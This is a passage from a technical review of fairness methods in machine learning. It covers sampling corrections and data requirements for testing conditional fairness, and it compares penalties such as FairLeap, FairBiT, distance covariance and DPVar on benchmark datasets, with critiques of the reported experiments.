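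Putting a confidence interval around such a figure requires more care. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original data and recalculates the result. Each new draw adds random variation of its own, so subtracting the sampling variance once is not enough. Lum and colleagues derived a second correction and tested all three versions on 5,000 people in 100 equal groups. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance:

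| | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real differences between groups | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Large real differences | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction can change the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on Adult and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age bands. The uncorrected intervals indicated differences between the groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. There were too few data to tell whether the classifier treated the groups equally.

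Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, show that the gaps for single occupations can be unstable. They trained 200 language models to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography, using 50 random samples each of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies. The proportions of men and women in every occupation stayed fixed. Among surgeons, 15% of whom were women, most models trained on the smaller samples recognized men at a higher rate than women, but some recognized women at a higher rate. A data owner with only one of those samples could have reached the wrong conclusion about which sex was at a disadvantage.

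Jourdan and colleagues also found empty cells when they compared the stability of the gaps across occupations. They had to leave out 15 of the 28 occupations because, for each one, at least one sample had no predictions of that occupation for one of the sexes. Each sample also produced a different model, so part of the instability comes from training, and better measurement alone would not remove it.

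### How much data any method needs

No choice of loss can make up for too few people. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many samples one needs to tell whether two variables are independent given a third. In the case of conditional fairness, the question is whether a classifier's decisions Ŷ are independent of S given F, when Ŷ and S are both binary. The required number is proportional to

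$$\max\left(\frac{|F|^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^2},\ \min\left(\frac{|F|^{7/8}}{\varepsilon},\ \frac{|F|^{6/7}}{\varepsilon^{8/7}}\right)\right)$$

Here ε is the smallest violation the test must detect, measured as the total variation distance between the true distribution of (Ŷ, S, F) and the nearest distribution that satisfies conditional fairness exactly. With this many samples, the test gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time, whether the decisions are exactly fair or at least ε away from fair. The owner can repeat the test to make it more reliable.

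The bounds match, so a test exists that needs only this many samples, up to a constant factor, and no test can manage with fewer. With ε = 0.1, which implies a ΔCF of at least 0.20, the formula gives:

| | 14 values | 1,400 values |
|---|---|---|
| \|F\|^(1/2) / ε² | 374 | 3,742 |
| \|F\|^(7/8) / ε | 101 | 5,661 |
| \|F\|^(6/7) / ε^(8/7) | 133 | 6,911 |
| Whole formula | 374 | 5,661 |

These numbers show roughly how the data requirement grows, with 100 times as many values requiring about 15 times as much data. They are not actual sample sizes, because the theorem leaves the constant factors unspecified.

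The requirement grows more slowly than the number of values because the test combines weak evidence from many of them. For each value of F, it estimates the square of

$$P(\hat{Y}=0,S=0)\,P(\hat{Y}=1,S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=0,S=1)\,P(\hat{Y}=1,S=0)$$

which is zero when Ŷ and S are independent at that value. The square multiplies four probabilities together, so an unbiased estimate needs at least four people. Values with fewer than four people contribute nothing. The hardest case is therefore unfairness spread over many rare values, where the owner has to collect enough data for four people to share the same rare value.

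Such a test can show that decisions are unfair in some occupation without showing which one. To measure the gap in every occupation to within about 0.10, an owner needs roughly 200 men and 200 women in each. That is 5,600 people for 14 occupations and 560,000 for 1,400, so the sample needed for these measurements grows in proportion to the number of occupations.

The test of Canonne and colleagues is hard to use directly because its constants are unspecified. *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2023) makes it practical by shuffling the data. For conditional fairness, this means shuffling the sex labels among people with the same occupation, which removes any real connection between sex and decisions within that occupation. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large the test statistic gets by chance. The paper proves that this version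 needs the same amount of data as the original test, up to constant factors, while the classical chi-squared test does markedly worse when there are many categories. An owner could also calculate ΔCF on the shuffled data to find out how much of the measured value is noise.

The number of values matters more when unfairness is measured as mutual information. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) gives an upper bound on the data needed to detect a given amount of conditional mutual information. For binary Ŷ and S and a small threshold, the bound grows as |F|^(7/8), apart from logarithmic factors, so going from 14 to 1,400 values multiplies it by about 56. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel conjecture that no test can do better, but they have proved this only for some combinations of the parameters.

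These figures all concern the decisions of a single classifier. A data owner who sells a representation has to check Z itself, which is harder because Z takes many more values than a yes-or-no decision. If Z is ten binary digits, it has 1,024 possible values. With 14 occupations and ε = 0.1, Canonne and colleagues' general formula then gives about 17,000 instead of 374. Most encoders output continuous numbers, for which these formulas do not give a finite limit.

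The lower bounds apply to checking whether a classifier is conditionally fair, not to producing one that is. For example, an owner could satisfy conditional fairness without any data by approving everybody. But an owner who wants a useful classifier and wants to know whether it is fair faces these bounds with LAFTR, DCFR or any other method.

### A scaling test without an adversary

A method without an adversary also got worse as the number of cells grew in a 2026 experiment. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced OptFair, which puts explicit limits on the fairness gaps. One version adjusts how heavily different mistakes are penalized during training, and the other corrects the predictions of a finished model.

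They built three tasks from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They formed the groups by combining up to three attributes (young, male and black hair) and the classes by combining up to four others, such as smiling and having a big nose. The criterion was equalized odds, so the class was the conditioning variable, and the limit on the gaps was 0.05:

| | 2 groups, 4 classes | 4 groups, 8 classes | 8 groups, 16 classes |
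|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Bias, no fairness constraint | 0.146 | 0.437 | 0.714 |
| Bias, OptFair during training | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.348 |
| Bias, OptFair after training | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.260 |
| Accuracy, no fairness constraint | 75.8% | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Accuracy, OptFair during training | 75.2% | 58.5% | 48.9% |
| Accuracy, OptFair after training | 75.2% | 60.9% | 46.4% |

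With eight cells, both versions came close to the limit. With 128, the version that acts during training exceeded it sevenfold, and accuracy was 7.4 percentage points lower than without a constraint. OptFair removed 59% of the bias in the smallest task, 79% in the middle one and about half in the largest, so the share it removed did not fall steadily. Much of the increase in the remaining bias occurred because the unconstrained model became more biased.

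The experiment cannot show how much of the deterioration comes from the conditioning variable, because the numbers of groups and classes increased together and extra classes also make prediction harder. Within each true class, equalized odds here compares each group's rate of each prediction with the overall rate. This takes 32 comparisons in the smallest task and 2,048 in the largest. If the reported bias is the largest of these differences, as the form of the constraints suggests, some of the increase may also be sampling error, since the maximum of 2,048 noisy estimates tends to be higher than the maximum of 32.

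## Penalties that measure the gaps without an adversary

A model that predicts from F alone is conditionally fair because it gives everyone with the same value of F the same prediction, but it ignores every other column. Ghassemi and colleagues tried this on four datasets. On the one that records self-reported drug use, a network that used all the columns ranked a random cannabis user above a random non-user 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a network that used only education.

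An owner can keep the other columns by training a separate model for each value of F and applying a method for demographic parity to each one. But each model then has little training data, as Xu and colleagues objected. The drug data cover 1,885 people at nine levels of education, which leaves about 200 people per model on average.

Ghassemi and colleagues propose two methods, FairLeap and FairBiT, that train one model on everyone and add a penalty for differences between men and women at the same level of F. Both methods compute the penalty with a formula, so there is no second network to train.

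### FairLeap

Both methods use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. For yes-or-no decisions, the distance is the difference in approval rates. For scores, it also detects differences between groups with the same average. If every man scores 0.5, while half of the women score 0.3 and half score 0.7, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.2.

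FairLeap computes this distance at each level and takes a weighted average:

$$\sum_f q(f)\,W\big(P_0^f, P_1^f\big)$$

Here P with subscript s and superscript f is the distribution of the model's outputs in one cell, and the weights q(f) add up to 1. Ghassemi and colleagues consider three sets of weights. Suppose 1,000 women and 100 men apply for loans:

| Income level | Women | Men | Gap in approval rates | Equal weights | Weights by share of all applicants | Average of the two sexes' shares |
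|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Low | 100 | 70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Penalty | | | | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Weighting the gap at each income level by that level's share of all applicants gives exactly ΔCF for yes-or-no decisions. Here ΔCF is only 0.08 because most applicants are women with high incomes, although 70% of the men face the gap of 0.40. Averaging the two sexes' shares corrects for this by giving the men's and women's income distributions equal weight.

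A small distance between scores does not guarantee equal decisions. If every man scores 0.49 and every woman 0.51, the distance is 0.02, but all of the women and none of the men pass a cutoff of 0.50.

Computing time depends on how many pairs of people the method compares. For n people, FairBiT's computing time grows as n². FairLeap compares people only within levels, so its computing time grows as n²/|F| when people are spread evenly over |F| levels. For 1,000 people at ten levels, FairLeap compares on the order of 100,000 pairs and FairBiT compares a million. On the full Law School dataset of about 21,000 students, FairBiT took around two hours to train one model and FairLeap took less than ten minutes, though part of the difference came from FairBiT's unoptimized code.

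More levels make FairLeap faster but leave fewer people in each. Ghassemi and colleagues trained on batches of 128 students at ten levels, which is about six men and six women per level if the sexes are equally common. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.23 in groups that small, even for a perfectly fair yes-or-no model that approves half of all applicants. Their sampling guaranteed each batch at least one person from every level, but a gap can't be measured in a level with only one person.

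### FairBiT

FairBiT matches the whole distribution of men with the whole distribution of women. It scores each match by the difference in the model's outputs plus a constant C times the distance between the two people's levels of F. Ghassemi and colleagues argue that if C is large enough, the matching with the lowest total score pairs people only within the same level. They conclude that the penalty is then equivalent to a measure that gives any match across levels an infinite score.

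That can be true only if F has the same distribution in both groups. In their loan example, 60% of the men have low incomes but 10% of the women do, so at least half of the men must be matched with women at another income level, however large C is. With infinite costs, the measure would therefore be infinite for every lender. FairBiT's cost is finite, but it includes differences between income levels, which conditional fairness allows.

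This can make an unfair lender look better than a fair one. The unfair lender in the example approves 80%, 60% and 40% of men at the high, medium and low levels, and 20 percentage points fewer women at each. Suppose a fair lender approves 70%, 50% and 30% of both sexes. With the levels numbered 1 to 3 and squared distances, as in the experiments, the cheapest matching is the same for both lenders:

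| Men's level | Matched women's level | Share of men | Difference in approval, unfair lender | Difference in approval, fair lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 10% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Low | Medium | 30% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Low | High | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Medium | High | 30% | 0 | 0.20 |
| High | High | 10% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The cost of crossing levels is the same for both lenders, and Ghassemi and colleagues subtract it when they report results. This leaves 0.08 for the unfair lender and 0.20 for the fair one. Raising C does not help, because this matching already has the lowest possible crossing cost. The matching also depends on the numbering of the levels, and for occupations that numbering is arbitrary.

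Something similar may have happened on the Law School data. Raising FairBiT's penalty weight from 0.77 to 10 reduced its own measure from 0.018 to 0.001, but the average gap within levels rose by about half. FairLeap avoids the problem because it never compares people at different levels.

### The comparison on four datasets

Ghassemi and colleagues tested both methods against DCFR, Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method and several others, with ten runs per setting:

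| Dataset | Prediction | Sensitive attribute | Conditioning variable F | Levels of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Cannabis use | Gender | Education | 9 |
| Law School | First-year grades | Gender | Admission test score, in tenths | 10 |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | Share of Black residents | Median income, in tenths | 10 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | Occupation | 10 or 12 |

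The appendix gives ten levels for Adult but numbers them 0 to 11. Twelve is more likely, since the study merged three of the 14 occupations into one. Either way, none of the four datasets has as many levels as the 14 in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so the results provide little evidence about a conditioning variable with hundreds of values.

FairBiT had settings on the best trade-off frontier for all four datasets when its own measure defined fairness. The same was true of the equally weighted FairLeap under its own measure. DCFR reached the frontier only on Law School, and only under the equally weighted measure. The table below shows one setting of each method on two datasets. For DCFR, it is the setting with the smallest gap, and for the new methods it is one that keeps most of the accuracy. The gaps are weighted by how common each level is and appear to be in hundredths:

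| Method | Drug, correct rankings | Drug, gap | Law School, squared error | Law School, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85% | 6.3 | 0.76 | 15.4 |
| F only | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| DCFR | 80% | 2.4 | 0.73 | 5.0 |
| FairBiT | 84% | 1.4 | 0.77 | 3.6 |
| FairLeap, equal weights | 82% | 1.7 | 0.78 | 1.5 |

FairLeap removed 90% of the Law School gap with a small increase in error. A higher penalty weight reduced the gap to 0.2 but raised the error to 0.80, almost the same as that of the model that used only F, so it brought little benefit over this simplest solution.

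The Adult results are hard to trust. FairBiT with a penalty weight of 0.0001, which is practically no penalty, had a gap of 5.7. The network with no penalty had a gap of 41.8, with a standard deviation of 37.4 across runs. DCFR's gap ranged from 25 to 61. Two nearly identical networks should not differ sevenfold, so something other than the fairness method, such as the scale of the outputs, probably explains the differences. DCFR's large gaps on Adult are therefore weak evidence against it.

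The poor results of Zhang and colleagues' method on Drug, Adult and Law School are hard to interpret too. Ghassemi and colleagues ran it with and without F as an input to the adversary, but on every dataset except Adult, the results of both versions, including standard deviations, are identical to the last digit. That would be very unlikely if the second adversary had really used F. Ghassemi and colleagues also ran the method at only one setting because, they said, it has no parameter for trading accuracy against fairness, but Zhang and colleagues' update rule includes an adjustable weight. So these experiments don't show that giving F to an adversary fails.

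LAFTR was not among the methods tested. The most similar method tested was DCFR, which had a harder task than FairLeap or FairBiT because it is meant to make the whole representation fair, not just one model's predictions.

Neither method requires a new person's sex once the model is trained, which is a practical advantage. During training, a separate team can hold the sensitive data, calculate the penalty's gradient and pass only the gradient to the people building the model. Ghassemi and colleagues, most of whom work at J.P. Morgan, note that financial firms often separate these teams.

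### Penalties for sensitive attributes with many values

FairLeap and FairBiT assume two groups. Two more recent penalties handle ages, percentages and combinations of attributes, but they are designed for demographic parity and do not condition on F.

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, penalize distance covariance. It measures whether people who differ more in S also tend to differ more in their predictions:

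$$E\big[|\hat{Y}-\hat{Y}'|\,|S-S'|\big] + E|\hat{Y}-\hat{Y}'|\;E|S-S'| - 2E\big[|\hat{Y}-\hat{Y}'|\,|S-S''|\big]$$

The primes mark other people drawn at random. The result is zero only if predictions are independent of S, so it detects patterns that ordinary correlation misses. For the earlier vendor who approves the 40-year-olds and refuses the 20- and 60-year-olds, the formula gives 8.89 + 7.90 − 14.81 = 1.98.

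Lee and colleagues compare two versions of the penalty for several sensitive attributes. CCdCov joins the attributes into one vector and measures that vector's distance covariance with the predictions. JdCov also includes relationships among the attributes. If age and ethnicity are related in the data, no change to the predictions can bring JdCov to zero, and training can become unstable at high penalty weights.

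They tested both on the COMPAS data with gender, four ethnic categories and age as the sensitive attributes. The error below is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The other columns show how much of the variance in predictions comes from differences between the subgroups' averages. All figures are means over ten runs on validation data:

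| Penalty weight | Error, CCdCov | Variance between subgroups, CCdCov | Error, JdCov | Variance between subgroups, JdCov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2152 | 34% | 0.2152 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.2169 | 22% | 0.2199 | 13% |
| 40 | 0.2215 | 12% | 0.2242 | 8% |
| 80 | 0.2239 | 9% | 0.2265 | 7% |

At the highest weight, CCdCov removed about three quarters of the variance between subgroups, and the model lost a quarter of its advantage over always predicting 50%. Under JdCov, another measure that compares the subgroups' full distributions of predictions began to get worse at weights above 40.

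Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, penalize only differences in average predictions. Their measure, DPVar, is the variance of the average prediction across values of S:

$$DPVar = Var\big(E[\hat{Y} \mid S]\big)$$

With two groups, DPVar equals the squared gap between their averages times the product of the groups' shares. For the imaginary lender with 100 men and 100 women, that is 0.25 × 0.32² ≈ 0.026. Small groups again have little effect on the result. If a lender approved widowed people 50 percentage points less often than everyone else, and they made up 2% of applicants, DPVar would be 0.005. If married people made up 52% of applicants, the same gap between them and everyone else would give 0.062.

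When S consists of several continuous attributes, almost no two people share the same values, so the owner has to estimate the model's average output for each profile. An earlier method used a grid with 18 values per attribute, which would require 3.6 trillion points for ten attributes. Petrulionyte and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the model's output from S. This reverses the adversary's task because S is now the input, so ten attributes require only ten inputs. The second network learns the current averages without opposing the model, which then lowers its predictions for people whose profiles have above-average predictions and raises them for the rest.

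The benchmark included two ways of computing the model's updates. FBO uses an exact formula for the gradient, and ITD traces how the second network's training responds to changes in the model. The tests covered 21 datasets with 11 random seeds each, and S had between 3 and 20 continuous attributes. These were ordinary columns rather than demographic data, chosen so that enforcing fairness would increase error. ITD most often had the lowest error at each of three limits on DPVar, and FBO came second at the strictest and loosest limits.

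A second test used real demographic data on 1,994 US communities, with ten attributes covering race, age, birthplace and English proficiency. FBO and ITD were again among the best methods, but so was a much simpler method that penalizes linear relationships between S and a linear model's predictions. The simpler method's entire search took 0.58 seconds, while the median training time was 9.4 seconds for FBO and 47 seconds for ITD.

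Groups with equal average scores can still receive very different decisions. In the example where every man scores 0.5 and the women score 0.3 or 0.7, DPVar is zero, but with a cutoff of 0.6, half of the women and no men are approved. Petrulionyte and colleagues warn against using DPVar as a substitute for full demographic parity.

An owner could adapt DPVar to conditional fairness by training one network to predict the output from S and F and another to predict it from F alone, then penalizing the average squared difference between their predictions. The penalty would be zero only if the average outputs were equal across S at every value of F. Petrulionyte and colleagues did not test this adaptation.

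### Shuffling the sensitive attribute

Another approach keeps an adversary but gives it an easier task. In 2020, Romano, Bates and Candès proposed giving each person a fake value of S, drawn from the people with the same label. The adversary sees a prediction, a label and a value of S, and decides whether that value is real or fake. If the model satisfies equalized odds, the real and fake data have the same distribution, so the adversary can only guess.

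This approach suits a sensitive attribute S with many values, because the adversary only has to tell real values of S from fake ones, however many groups there are. Realistic fakes are hard to produce when S combines several attributes. *FairICP* (Lai and Guan, 2024) avoids estimating the joint distribution of race, gender and age for each label. It instead estimates how the label depends on S, which is easier, and uses that estimate to shuffle the real values of S among people, favoring shuffles that leave each person's label plausible. The paper reports a better trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds than earlier methods, in simulations and on real data.

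With a conditioning variable in place of the label, the owner could shuffle S among people with the same value of F. The adversary could also receive Z in place of the prediction, which would protect the whole representation. For two groups, its best possible score, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1, would be

$$2\sum_f P(f)\,P(S=0 \mid f)\,P(S=1 \mid f)\,TV_f$$

This is exactly twice DCFR's best score. Shuffling would therefore share DCFR's weakness of giving little weight to occupations where one sex is rare.

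### Protecting a prediction or a representation

FairLeap, FairBiT and the penalties of Lee and colleagues and of Petrulionyte and colleagues each measure the output of one model. Like an adversary that receives only predictions, they leave the representation unprotected. The networks in Ghassemi and colleagues' experiments had 20 units in their last hidden layer, and nothing in the penalty prevented someone from inferring a person's sex from those 20 numbers. In Madras and colleagues' transfer test, an encoder trained with a penalty on its predictions was much less fair on new tasks than one trained with LAFTR.

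An owner could apply the same penalties to Z, since the Wasserstein distance and distance covariance both work on lists of numbers. If either were exactly zero, every classifier built on Z would satisfy demographic parity. A value above zero does not limit how far a vendor's classifier can depart from parity. Suppose Z is a whole number with the same distribution in both sexes, and the encoder adds 0.001 for women. The Wasserstein distance is at most 0.001, but a vendor can separate men from women perfectly by looking at the third decimal place.

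The total variation distance in this example is 1, and so is the best LAFTR adversary's score. A small trained adversary might fail to detect a difference in the third decimal place. But LAFTR's objective estimates a quantity that bounds the harm any vendor could do, so a stronger adversary gives the owner a better estimate of that harm. Calculating the Wasserstein distance more precisely would still give at most 0.001.

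*Kernel-based Equalized Odds* (Ni and Huo, 2025) defines a measure designed for representation learning that needs no adversary and covers both demographic parity and equalized odds. Computing it exactly takes time proportional to the square of the number of people, while an approximation takes time proportional to the number itself. The paper also proves a bound on how far an estimate from a sample is likely to be from the true value, but it leaves most of the experimental testing to future work.
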